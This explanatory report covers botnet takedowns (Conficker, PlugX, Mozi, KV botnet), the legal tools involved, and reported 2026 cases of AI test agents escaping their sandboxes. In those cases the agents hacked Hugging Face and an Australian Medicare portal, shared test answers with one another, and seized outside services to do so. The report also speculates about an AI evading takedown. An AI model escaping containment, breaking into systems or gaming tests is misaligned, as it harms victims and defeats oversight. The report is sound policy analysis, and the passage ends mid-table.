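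Infections typically peaked around the end of 2010 and then fell by a roughly constant percentage each week. The researchers described the fall with the formula

bots(t) = H × e^(−γ(t − T))

where H is the number of infections at the peak, T is the week of the peak and γ is the rate of decline. In the median country γ was 0.009 a week, which works out at a fall of 37% a year. At that rate the number of infected machines halves about every 77 weeks, and a million of them would take nearly 15 years to fall to 1,000. Asghari told CIO's *Cleaning up botnets takes years, if ever, to complete* that the remaining victims "might remain infected forever".

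Several countries, including Germany, Japan and Australia, had set up national centres to speed up the cleanup of infected machines. The centres typically told internet providers which of their customers had infected machines, and offered those customers help. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that infections peaked lower or fell faster in these countries. Chance alone would produce a difference in the rate of decline as large as the one they found about half the time. The test covered only a handful of countries with centres, so it could have missed a modest benefit, but it should have detected a large one.

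Some providers may have ignored Conficker because nobody was using it any more. That would have been a mistake, because an infected machine was probably open to other malware too. About 15% of the addresses that contacted the sinkhole for GameOver Zeus, a later and more dangerous botnet, also appeared in Conficker's records. Comparing the records day by day gave an overlap of 6%.

Two North American providers that did warn infected customers said some customers ignored repeated messages and others soon caught the worm again. Both providers had relatively low peak infection rates, though, so the warnings may have helped. Finland also had consistently low rates. Its regulator, national computer emergency team and main providers had been working together on infected machines since 2005, well before Conficker.

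After allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows, differences in software piracy and general technological development explained 78% of the variation in how badly Conficker hit each country. People with pirated copies often turned off automatic updates. The researchers concluded that automatic updates and unattended clean-ups were among the strongest tools, which work even if the machine's owner never reads a warning. They recommended giving these tools to users of pirated copies as well.

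### PlugX and the $7 address

PlugX lets an intruder control a computer remotely and steal its files. Chinese espionage groups have used it since 2008. In 2020 a group that researchers call Mustang Panda added the ability to spread by USB drive, which could carry it to computers with no internet connection.

A USB drive infected with PlugX looked normal, but opening it started the malware, which then showed the user their own files from a hidden folder. PlugX could copy itself to the computer and infect other drives plugged in later, all without contacting its command server. In *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road*, Szappanos described outbreaks that began in Papua New Guinea in August 2022 and later appeared in Ghana, Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria.

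Every copy of this variant contacted the same internet address. On 21 September 2023, Félix Aimé and Charles Meslay of the French security company Sekoia found no server answering there. They took over the address for $7, set up a sinkhole and were soon receiving about 1,000 requests a second. *Unplugging PlugX* (Aimé and Meslay, 2024) reports requests from 90,000 to 100,000 addresses a day. Over six months, they saw more than 2.5 million addresses in over 170 countries, though many of these must have been the same computers under new addresses.

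Whoever held the address could also send commands, because PlugX had no reliable way of checking who sent them. The researchers found two ways to use this to remove the malware. They could send PlugX's own self-delete command, a single short message that worked on every infected computer but left infected USB drives as they were. Or they could send a new program that also cleaned a USB drive if one was plugged in at the time, which was more intrusive because it rearranged the owner's folders. Neither method could reach a drive that wasn't plugged in or a computer that was never online.

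### Removing PlugX country by country

Sekoia worried that deleting software from other people's computers might be illegal and left the decision to each country's authorities, according to The Record's *China-linked PlugX malware infections found in more than 170 countries*. Sekoia built a website where officials could choose which networks to clean. The Paris prosecutor's office and the cyber unit of the Gendarmerie, one of France's national police forces, supervised the work.

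According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal*, 34 countries requested the sinkhole's records and 22 were interested in removing the malware, but only ten did so. The campaign sent 59,475 removal messages to 5,539 addresses, mostly using the simpler command.

The FBI ran the American part with the French police. It first tested that the self-delete command did not harm legitimate files. It then used the server to get each infected machine's address and send the command to the machines in the United States. A judge issued the first of nine warrants on 28 August 2024, and the last expired on 3 January 2025. The operation removed PlugX from about 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department and FBI Conduct International Operation to Delete Malware*.

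At least 45,000 American addresses had contacted the server since September 2023. Because addresses change, we can't use this figure to calculate how many infected computers the FBI missed, but in December 2024 it still believed that numerous computers were infected. A USB drive could also reinfect some of the computers the FBI had cleaned.

The United States still named a culprit. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application*, an FBI agent wrote that the Chinese government paid Mustang Panda to provide malware. The agent also asked the judge to keep the operation secret, in case the hackers changed the malware to protect it. The hackers had lost the address more than a year earlier, and Sekoia had described the takeover publicly in April 2024. But the worry had some basis, because Aimé and Meslay had warned that anyone able to intercept the traffic could also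 send commands. The self-delete command would have worked just as well if nobody had known who wrote PlugX.

### A botnet that replaced its losses

Malware that is deleted remotely may also come back if it can still spread. Mozi, a botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices, appeared in 2019. Infected devices passed instructions and copies of the malware to each other, without a central command server. In late 2023, either its creators or the Chinese authorities sent out an update that shut the malware down. Many people thought this had ended Mozi.

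*MoZombie*, by Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen, still found an average of about 12,500 Mozi-infected devices a day in 2025. Earlier researchers had counted about 17,000 in 2022. Half of the infections lasted less than 11 hours, but the total hardly fell, so Mozi must have been infecting devices about as fast as it lost them. Some devices stayed online for months and helped the others find each other. Just 83 of them appeared in the contact lists of 71% of the network.

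Nobody seemed to be running Mozi. Over ten months the researchers saw no new versions of the malware, no new instructions and no attempts to exploit recently discovered flaws. Mozi apparently survived on old, unpatched devices, including some that people had only just connected. At one Pakistani internet provider, the number of infected addresses rose from 4 to 1,014, probably because somebody had added old equipment to the network. The infected devices still followed their original instructions, so Mozi's creators could return and use them.

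Mohammed and colleagues suggest disrupting the Mozi network by removing its long-lived devices or by filling the other devices' contact lists with false entries. Either might work without holding anyone responsible for Mozi. But removing the long-lived devices would require finding their owners or getting legal authority to act on the devices remotely.

### Warrants without a defendant

American law already lets officials act against machines and other property without first charging anybody. Rule 41, the federal rule on search warrants, requires a warrant to identify "the person or property to be searched", according to Open Casebook's *Government Hacking*, so a warrant can name property alone. The PlugX case was formally about infected computers and had no defendant.

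Normally a judge can authorise searches only within one federal court district. An exception for botnets lets one judge approve remote searches nationwide if the computers are in five or more districts and somebody has damaged them without permission. Infecting a computer counts as damaging it. The FBI has also used warrants when it knew who was responsible. In *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41*, Forry requested one in 2023 for the computers in the Snake malware network, which the FBI had traced to officers in Centre 16 of Russia's FSB.

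Two other procedures can work without a named defendant. A company can sue unknown people as "John Does", as Microsoft did to disrupt TrickBot. The government can bring a forfeiture case against property itself, such as a domain name or cryptocurrency.

| Procedure | What the court needs | Whose cooperation it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Remote search warrant for a botnet | Probable cause of a computer crime, and damaged machines in at least five districts | Whoever holds the command server, unless investigators can reach the machines another way, and internet providers to notify owners |
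| Lawsuit against John Does | Harm to whoever is suing | Hosting companies and registries within the court's reach |
| Forfeiture case against property | A link between the property and a crime | Whoever holds the property, such as a registry or cryptocurrency exchange |

The government doesn't need the owners' consent to act on infected machines. It argues that a hacked router is an instrument of crime, which it may seize even if the owner is innocent. It must still make a reasonable effort to notify the owner. For both PlugX and the KV botnet, the FBI asked internet providers to pass the notice on to their customers, because it often knew only a machine's IP address.

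None of these procedures was designed for an AI that nobody owns. The botnet exception applies to the investigation of a particular crime, and the law defining that crime punishes "whoever" knowingly sends harmful code. That word covers people and organisations. Investigators could probably get a warrant while they did not know who was behind an AI, or if they suspected a person of releasing it. If they established that no person had committed the crime, a judge might decide that the exception no longer applied. A John Doe lawsuit could face a similar problem, since the court expects the name to stand for a real person.

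The exception also covers only computers that somebody has damaged. It would cover thousands of routers that an AI had broken into, but might not cover a server the AI had rented. In that case the government would need to take an ordinary warrant or court order to the hosting company. The PlugX warrants covered only computers in the United States, so cleaning machines elsewhere was up to other countries' authorities.

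### The KV botnet, whose operators fought back

Removing malware is much harder when somebody is defending the infected machines, as the KV botnet shows. It consisted of home and small-office routers, most of them so old that Cisco and NetGear no longer updated them. Volt Typhoon, the Chinese campaign against American infrastructure, used the routers to make its traffic look local. Restarting a router removed the malware but left the router open to reinfection.

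A judge in Texas approved the FBI's plan on 6 December 2023, and the government announced the operation in January 2024. The FBI used the botnet's own communication system to find hundreds of infected routers in the United States and tell the malware to delete itself. It also changed some settings to make reinfection harder. Owners could reverse these changes, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41(b)(6)(B)*. The FBI asked for permission to act at any hour to give the hackers less chance to notice and respond.

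The operators noticed within days. *KV-botnet*, a report by the American network company Lumen, describes them working for eight hours straight on 8 December and nearly ten the next day. Between 8 and 11 December they contacted 3,045 devices, including about a third of all the NetGear ProSAFE firewalls on the internet. Lumen estimates that they reinfected about a fifth of the devices. They also had backup servers, at least one of which was running before the judge signed the warrant.

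Lumen stopped carrying traffic to the operators' servers in December and to their replacements in January. By the end of January, it believed the main part of the botnet was no longer working. A related network called JDY, which the hackers used to scan for targets, had shrunk from about 1,500 devices to 650, apparently because they were busy trying to save the main part. By June 2026, JDY had more than 1,500 devices again, while the main part remained largely defunct, according to Lumen research cited in The Executive Brief's *Volt Typhoon botnet rebounds with 1,500 routers*.

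So the operation did lasting damage to the part of the botnet it targeted, even though a state-backed group tried to rebuild it. But the FBI needed help from a company that could watch the operators' new servers and cut them off. Other networks have recovered faster. IPIDEA, which routes customers' traffic through other people's devices, was back to nearly half its size within hours of a disruption in January 2026, according to CyberScoop.

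### What the abandoned malware could not do

Conficker and PlugX make the defenders' job look easier than it would be against a capable AI. Conficker's author had chosen its defences in advance. The Honeynet Project found that two versions contained fixed lists of security companies' addresses, which infected machines would not contact. The worm could not add to these lists or detect that researchers had registered its domain names. The list of domain names grew from 250 to 50,000 because a person had watched what the working group was doing and written a new version. After the author stopped writing new versions, the defenders could keep using the same method for years.

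PlugX was even easier to counter because it depended on one address, and the same message could delete it from every computer. In the eleven months between Sekoia's takeover of the address and the first American warrant, no copy of PlugX switched to another server or stopped accepting the delete command. An AI that monitored its own copies might notice some of them disappearing, work out why and change the rest before officials in a second country had decided whether to take part.

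Botnet operators already prepare for takedowns. According to Krebs on Security (2026), the operators of the Kimwolf botnet have been experimenting with anonymity networks as a backup way of sending commands. An AI might be able to set up a similar backup for itself, and it would not have to write a start date into its code, which gave defenders weeks of warning in Conficker's case.

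## AI agents that broke into other organisations in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. An AI agent is a model that can use software tools and work through a long task without a person approving each step. The agents belonged to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, but nobody had told them to attack anyone. For a week after the break-in ended, neither company knew that the agents were OpenAI's.

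Conficker and PlugX could only follow instructions that people had written in advance, whereas these agents chose a target and worked out for themselves how to break in. They also had an owner, so the case shows fairly clearly which parts of the response depended on the agents having one.

### How a test got out

To measure how well its models could find and exploit security flaws, OpenAI switched off some of the usual safeguards and ran the models in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. Two models took part in the break-in. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sold to the public in a more restricted form. The other, a research model that OpenAI had no plans to release, did most of the hacking.

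According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents got onto the internet on 8 July through a flaw in an internal software service. They guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and went looking for them. Agents in separate runs of the test also left messages for one another, so one could use what another had found.

| Date in July 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 | The agents reach the public internet |
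| 11–13 | They break into Hugging Face's systems and download private data |
| 13 | Hugging Face cuts off their access |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces the intrusion without knowing which model was behind it |
| 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder got any OpenAI data |
| 19 | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads it to investigate the test |
| 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and starts shutting the test down |
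| 21 | OpenAI tells the public |

### Stopped before anyone knew the source

Hugging Face ended the intrusion itself, a week before OpenAI recognised the agents as its own. According to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, the last action Hugging Face recovered took place at 14:14 UTC on 13 July, after its security team had cut network access.

Hugging Face then closed the flaws the agents had used, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes these repairs and states that the company still did not know which model was behind the attack. The company thought the model might be a commercial one that someone had tricked into misbehaving, or a freely downloadable one with no restrictions, but the repairs were the same in either case.

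Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions from logs that the agents had left on a code sandbox, according to the extract posted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*. Its staff used AI to read the records in hours, when they would have expected it to take days. They first tried commercial models, but those refused to process the attack commands, so they ran an open model on their own computers. A victim can therefore learn a good deal about an AI intruder without help from the AI's owner, at least when the intruder leaves records on a machine that investigators can access.

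But Hugging Face had protected only itself, and nothing it had done would have stopped the agents from attacking another company. The agents' test was still running at OpenAI, and on 19 July agents there took control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems. One group, running on a different internal model, used keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and that activity finally set off the alert.

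### How OpenAI recognised its own agents

OpenAI found the connection to the Hugging Face intrusion by chance, while following up the alert of 19 July. Its investigators came across an account on an outside service where the agents had been storing files, including Hugging Face credentials, so they contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the intrusion. Its own investigation had also found the outside account and the name of an OpenAI server.

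The server name might eventually have led Hugging Face to OpenAI without any help, but it could also have meant that somebody had broken into OpenAI and was attacking from there. Comparing the two companies' records largely settled the question within a day.

By then Hugging Face had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. OpenAI's admission gave investigators a company to question. It also reduced the risk that anyone would blame a foreign government. Attribution is useful in this way even if the culprit is never punished.

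OpenAI took longer than Hugging Face to explain what had happened. On 29 July, Forlini's *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's short list with Hugging Face's 23-page account. OpenAI later published the technical report and let in three outside researchers, two from METR, which evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices studying how the agents had reasoned and worked together (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Hugging Face could see what the agents had done to its systems, but only OpenAI could give the researchers access to OpenAI's internal records.

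### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research spending on medicine. The agent tried to get non-public data from one Australian health agency and failed. Then, early on 19 June in Canberra (18 June in the United States), it broke into a statistics website run by Services Australia, which is responsible for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It retrieved both public and non-public files.

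Nobody noticed the breach at the time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) traces what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November. OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August, after reviewing billions of agent runs. It told Services Australia four weeks later, on 10 September, by emailing an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff first saw the email about 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The news did not reach the prime minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator until 19 September.

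OpenAI took 83 days to tell the agency about the breach, and the Australian government took another nine days to tell its own leaders. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had seen patient records or kept access to the system. The government also had no evidence that the agent had reached personal information, but its investigation was still under way when the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public on 24 September.

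Albanese called the breach "unacceptable" and complained about the delay and the choice of mailbox. Hollingworth (2026), in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*, reported that three other government systems were potentially affected and that Albanese had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was disappointed. OpenAI apologised within days and promised its own Australian task force to prevent future attacks, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

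The government responded with a taskforce and a rapid review of how Australia handles AI incidents. Albanese also asked for urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026) reported that the inquiry would consider whether OpenAI itself could face criminal charges. On 1 December, Information Age listed the consequences as the taskforce, the review and stronger support for an AI safety law in 2027. It did not list a prosecution.

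A police referral would make it necessary to prove intent, which would be difficult because OpenAI had asked for research and the agent broke in on its own. The request for an explanation was simpler because Albanese could put it directly to Altman, and OpenAI had reasons to answer, including its business in Australia and a law the government was about to write.

### Anthropic, Meta and Google

Agents from at least three companies besides OpenAI also broke into other organisations. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, said soon after the Hugging Face incident that its models had broken into three organisations during security tests. It had disclosed a fourth case by late September. A Meta model hacked another company after gaining internet access during testing, which Meta blamed on a "misconfiguration". Google confirmed that its Gemini model had hacked other companies too.

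The AI Security Institute, a testing body within the British government, also announced a serious failure to contain an agent, according to LawAI, a think tank on law and AI.

OpenAI also had earlier incidents it had not disclosed. In May, its agents took over a German wiki and RubyGems, a service for sharing code, to pass test answers to one another. Outside researchers uncovered this, according to *MIT Technology Review Examines Legal Gaps After AI Agent Cyberattacks* (2026), a summary by the news site Newsroom America.

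In every known case, an organisation could eventually identify the agent as its own. This may reflect how the cases were discovered more than how often agents escape. Companies found several of them by searching their own records, and nobody would have made such a search for an AI without an owner. The number of other intrusions therefore can't be estimated from these cases.

### Whose intention counts

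The main American hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986. Its central offences require that someone "intentionally" or "knowingly" entered a computer without permission. *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points out that the law assumes a human meant to break in.

The agents kept trying to get into Hugging Face, and in everyday language one might say they intended to, but an AI system cannot stand trial. American courts can convict a company, normally because a person acting for it committed the crime with the necessary intent. Kiran Raj, a former senior Justice Department official, said in *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (Tucker, 2026) that it would be hard to attribute an agent's intention to its company. He saw no sign that any of the companies had told their agents to enter another network.

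Michael Zweiback, a former federal cybercrime prosecutor, thought the Justice Department had laws it could use against a company that had tested its agents recklessly. The CFAA is an awkward fit, because its offence of recklessly causing damage applies only to someone who entered the computer intentionally.

Prosecutors might get further by showing what a company knew. If managers were practically certain that their agents would break into other networks and ran them anyway, a court might find that the managers acted knowingly. OpenAI acknowledges that one of its teams saw agents get onto the internet without permission in late May. That does not show that the company knew they would attack Hugging Face in July. But after so many disclosures, a company that repeated the same test with the same protections would struggle to argue that the result was unexpected.

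The FBI director, Kash Patel, told a congressional hearing in September 2026 that the bureau should pursue people who create rogue models "for the specific purpose and with the intention to commit a criminal act". He said it should not punish people who had made something lawfully if a criminal then altered it and passed it on. OpenAI fits neither description, because it had built its models lawfully and no criminal had altered them. The attorney general, Todd Blanche, promised more broadly to investigate anyone "associated with AI" who broke criminal law.

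The opposing view rests on a comparison with the Morris worm. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm that spread much faster than he had planned and disabled thousands of machines. A jury convicted him under the CFAA, and in 1991 a federal appeals court upheld the verdict. The court ruled that prosecutors had to prove Morris meant to enter the computers without authorisation, but not that he meant to do any harm. People who hold this view argue that losing control of a program did not excuse Morris and should not excuse an AI company.

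The comparison with Morris is useful for the damage but not for the entry, because Morris wrote the worm to get into other people's computers, whereas OpenAI had tried, not very successfully, to keep its agents out of them. His case would be a much better precedent against someone who told an AI to break into networks and then lost control of it. That person could be guilty of hacking even if the AI went on to attack targets they had never heard of, though a conviction would not stop the AI.

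Sokhansanj suggests that Congress may need to act. A new offence could, for instance, punish people who recklessly test or release dangerous agents, whether or not they intended a break-in. That would close much of the legal gap for companies like OpenAI, but it would do little about an AI whose maker had died or could not be found.

### The case for negligence

A civil claim would not need to show that anyone intended the intrusion. To win damages for negligence, a victim generally has to show that the company owed it a duty of care, failed to take reasonable precautions and so caused a loss. American courts sometimes use a formula that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. It treats a failure to take a precaution as careless if

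B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is the probability of harm without it and L is the size of the loss. Suppose better isolation for a test would cost $1 million and would remove a 5% chance of an escape that does $50 million of damage. The expected loss is $2.5 million, so leaving out the isolation would be negligent. This looks like the arithmetic of deterrence, except that the company in charge of the agent has to do the calculation. It therefore doesn't matter whether the agent cares about being punished.

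Much of the argument would be about P, meaning how likely an escape should have seemed to OpenAI beforehand. Its own report contains several facts that would help a claimant:

- On 27 June a monitoring tool picked up suspicious activity, which staff traced to the security test. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded an internal service, staff discovered that they had gained administrator-level control of it.
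- OpenAI resumed its security tests on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet the next day.

OpenAI could point out that, before resuming, it had taken the compromised service offline, withdrawn the shared credentials from new work, blocked the flaw the agents had used and reported that flaw to the software's developer. The agents escaped through a different flaw that nobody had known about. But the managers responsible for responding to incidents had not realised that the messages between agents were significant. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some of the early signs could have prompted it to act sooner.

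A victim would also face legal obstacles. The CFAA allows private lawsuits but excludes claims over negligently designed software. Many states also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, which might include much of the cost of investigating an intrusion and rebuilding servers. So a claim could fail even if a court thought OpenAI had been careless.

Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, compared the companies to someone who owns a tiger and leaves the cage unlocked. Under the traditional law on wild animals, the owner of an escaped tiger usually has to pay for the injuries it causes even if the cage was locked, because keeping a tiger is dangerous however careful the owner is. Courts have not settled whether to treat AI agents the same way. If they did, victims would no longer have to prove what precautions a company should have taken.

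Somebody also has to sue before a court will examine the choices that OpenAI made in June and July. Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, wanted a way to hold companies accountable for mistakes that lead to cyberattacks, but said his company would not take legal action for the time being, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *When Rogue AI Launches a Cyberattack, Who Is Legally Responsible?* (2026).

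### What the companies had to report

OpenAI probably had no legal duty to disclose these incidents under the AI laws of California, New York or Illinois. MIT Technology Review reported that those laws require developers to report only "critical safety incidents". An incident qualifies if it causes more than 50 deaths or injuries, causes $1 billion in damage, or involves deception by a model that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe.

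The break-ins at Hugging Face and Services Australia appear to fall far below the first two thresholds. To meet the third, regulators would have to show deception and a greater risk of catastrophe, not only that the agents had got around OpenAI's controls. A threshold based on deaths or dollars also works badly as an early warning. The agent in Australia did little apparent harm, but an agent with the same ability to get into a government system could do much more elsewhere.

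Below those thresholds, the AI laws give governments no power to demand information. State attorneys general have to rely on consumer protection law, which lets them demand documents from companies they suspect of unfair or deceptive practices. That could work if a company had misled its customers about how safe its agents were. It is less clearly suited to Hugging Face's complaint, which was about the agents' intrusion and had little to do with anything Hugging Face had bought from OpenAI.

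Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, had already opened a congressional investigation when he questioned Patel. Senators can't convict anyone or award damages through such an inquiry, but they can ask broader questions, such as what a company knew and when. The answers would matter in any later case about recklessness or negligence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told lawmakers that AI companies were asking for an exemption from liability and that he opposed it.

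All these measures give companies a reason to control their agents and disclose failures, but they may also give companies a reason to keep quiet. A company that searches its old records, as OpenAI did in August, may find evidence that a claimant or prosecutor can use. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) advises businesses to keep records of how they use AI agents. Governments could make that advice easier to follow by requiring prompt reports of smaller incidents and promising lighter penalties to companies that come forward.

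### What having an owner changed

The two OpenAI cases divide the work quite differently between victim and owner.

| Task | Hugging Face | Medicare portal |
|---|---|---|
| Notice the intrusion | Hugging Face, while it was happening | OpenAI, weeks later, from its own records |
| Protect the victim's systems | Hugging Face | Services Australia, after OpenAI's email |
| Identify the source | Both companies, by comparing records | OpenAI |
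| Tell the public | Hugging Face first, then OpenAI | The Australian government |
| Answer for what happened | OpenAI | OpenAI |

Hugging Face depended much less on the agents having an owner than Services Australia did. Its own monitoring caught the intrusion, although the agents were inside its systems for a weekend before staff cut them off on the Monday. It could have done the same if nobody had owned the agents. Services Australia missed the intrusion, and if OpenAI had not told it, the flaw might have stayed open until another intruder used it. Victims with the weakest defences would therefore lose the most if an AI had no owner, because an owner's records are most useful to them.

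Having an owner also made it possible to stop the agents themselves. OpenAI had lost control of what they were doing, which is the mildest form of having no owner. But the models were still running on computers it could switch off. On 20 July it blocked the security test and cut the research systems' outside connections. It later stopped all work with the research model and locked away the stored copies. If the agents had been running on rented or stolen machines under nobody's direction, Hugging Face could still have shut them out, but someone would have had to find those machines before turning them off.

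Even OpenAI took time to shut down the models. By 23 July its staff believed they had shut down every model in the research family, but they then found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July.

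## A simulated US cabinet facing rogue AI agents

In 2025 the American research organisation RAND had four groups of officials and researchers play a White House committee facing a cyberattack by AI agents that nobody controlled. Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in *Infinite Potential*, report that the players' preferred response depended heavily on who they thought was responsible. The agents had also spread around the world, so the players had to consider machines in other countries and what to do if removing the agents one machine at a time was hopeless.

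### What the players knew

The exercise, called Robot Insurgency, took two hours and needed no preparation. Participants played the senior officials who advise the president on national security, and a facilitator played the National Security Advisor. Of the 50 players across all runs, seven held or had held top government posts, ten were current or former government staff, and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Nine of the 12 players in the third run were junior analysts, while everyone in the fourth had government experience.

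In the first turn, the players learned that a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles and caused disruption across the United States. The attack had targeted self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power networks. Other countries reported similar attacks, and the government was struggling to work out who was behind them.

The second turn was set a week later. The players now heard that autonomous AI agents had carried out the attack, were spreading through computer systems worldwide and had begun taking over factories. Nobody knew the agents' goals, and the agents did not communicate.

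### A different response for each culprit

If China had launched the attack, the players considered it an act of war and wanted a forceful response that would also deter China from moving against Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad international coalition, preferably including China. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks before the agents spread further. The United States could hardly mobilise against China in the Taiwan Strait while asking for its help.

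The players needed attribution mainly to decide whom to work with, though it could also have helped them decide whom to punish. They also wanted to know whether the attack was an accident and whether more attacks were coming. Uncertainty about further attacks made them favour more aggressive action, which is dangerous when the culprit is also unknown.

The exercise gave the players the answer after a week. Hugging Face and OpenAI took about as long in July 2026, but they had an owner's records to compare. People investigating an AI that nobody owns might never be as certain as the players were in the second turn.

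The players also looked for "no-regret" measures, which would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that might be compromised, and planning how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. The government would need companies' help with these measures. The players doubted that it could shut down the riskiest machines without shutting down everything, since private firms had built and deployed them and some came from abroad. Some players proposed physical off switches, and two of the groups discussed the risks these might pose to security and civil rights.

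In the second turn, all four groups wanted to attack the AI but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from isolating a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics. They still saw a use for deterring other states, which might exploit the crisis. They also wanted a back channel to China, set up in advance, for discussing rogue AI. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised ordinary telecommunications, so officials would need another way to communicate.

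Two groups argued about whether to ask civilians to destroy machines that the AI could use. Some players thought this might be necessary, but others worried that people would wreck equipment the country needed for its recovery.

### What a two-hour game can show

An exercise like this shows fairly well what officials would ask for and which facts would change their minds. All four groups tied their response to attribution even though their members had very different experience, so the finding probably isn't peculiar to one group. But some of their interest in attribution came from RAND's design of the scenario, because the briefing left the culprit open and invited the players to discuss it.

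The exercise can't show how likely such an attack is, or whether any of the proposed measures would work. Many players thought an effective response to the AI might be nearly impossible, though the scenario had already placed the agents in systems all over the world. Every player was an American official, so nobody had to decide how China would respond to an offer of cooperation. RAND also made small changes between runs. It plans further runs in which players may be able to identify the attacker quickly or may have better-protected infrastructure. Those runs would show whether either change affects players' decisions.

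### Acting on computers in another country

If the agents had left copies of themselves on servers in a country that had nothing to do with launching them, American warrants like those for PlugX would not cover those servers. The United States would need the host country's consent to delete the copies, or a legal basis for acting without it. Otherwise the operation could violate the host's sovereignty, although governments disagree about how much interference that takes, and Britain has questioned whether sovereignty is a separate rule of international law.

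Lawyers usually start from two texts. *Draft articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts, with commentaries* (2001), by the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, sets out when a state is responsible for breaking international law and what may excuse it. The Tallinn Manual 2.0 (2017) gives the views of a group of experts brought together by a cyber defence centre in Estonia (Jensen, *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*, 2018). Neither text is a treaty, but governments use both to work out their own positions.

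**Countermeasures** are normally illegal acts that a state may take to make another state stop breaking the law. Hacking back into the other state's networks can be one. *The Plea of Necessity* (Arimatsu and Schmitt, 2021) stresses that countermeasures require a wrongful act for which a state is responsible. The response must come after that act and be roughly in proportion to the harm. If the host country did not launch the AI and has broken no duty of its own, the victim has nobody to take countermeasures against.

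The answer would be different for a country whose armed forces had deployed the AI. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) argues that a state is responsible for a system fielded by one of its organs, regardless of what carried out the individual action. That seems right for an AI weapon under military control. Lawyers would probably disagree more about one that had escaped and was attacking targets nobody had chosen.

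**The duty to prevent harm**, or due diligence, could make a host country responsible for a cyber operation it did not start. The Tallinn Manual says a state must take all feasible measures to end cyber operations from its territory that affect other states' rights and have serious adverse consequences for them. The manual's experts thought that a state without the means to stop an operation does not break this duty and need not accept foreign help. So the duty would apply most clearly to a government that knew about the copies, could remove them and chose not to. The victim state might then take countermeasures.

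This duty is disputed. CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, a guide from the same centre in Estonia, lists Israel, New Zealand, Britain and Canada among the countries that have described it as a voluntary norm, while a growing number, including Australia, treat it as binding. If the duty is limited to internationally wrongful acts, it may not cover an AI acting for no one. Germany's wording, "acts contrary to the rights of other States", fits an ownerless AI more easily because it focuses on the victim.

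**The plea of necessity** is the most promising ground for acting against an AI that nobody owns. It lets a state break an obligation to another state in an emergency, even if the other state did nothing wrong. Arimatsu and Schmitt call it "agnostic as to the source of the harm". According to CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*, the Dutch government says a state may rely on necessity without establishing where the damage came from. Norway says necessity could justify disrupting an attack that uses infrastructure in a third country, even if this violates that country's sovereignty.

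The conditions in Article 25 of the Commission's text are strict:

- The state must be protecting an essential interest from a grave and imminent danger. The attack on water and power in the RAND scenario would probably qualify. A dormant copy of the AI might not, because the danger has to be likely and not merely possible.
- The action must be the only way to protect that interest. A lawful alternative rules out necessity even if it is expensive or inconvenient. If the host is willing and able to remove the copies itself, the victim has to let it.
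- The action must not seriously harm an essential interest of another state or of the international community. Deleting a few copies might be acceptable, but disabling a data centre on which the host's hospitals depended probably would not, even if the victim stood to lose much more.
- The state must not have contributed to the emergency.

The last condition could be awkward for the United States if an American company had built the AI. A government is not automatically responsible for a company's mistake, but *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that international law already obliges states to regulate AI that might pose an existential risk. If that is right, a host country could say that the United States had helped cause the emergency by failing to regulate the AI.

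The results for a host that did not launch the AI look roughly like this:

| Situation | Countermeasures against the host | Necessity |
|---|---|---|
| The host is removing the copies effectively | No | No, because the victim has a lawful alternative |
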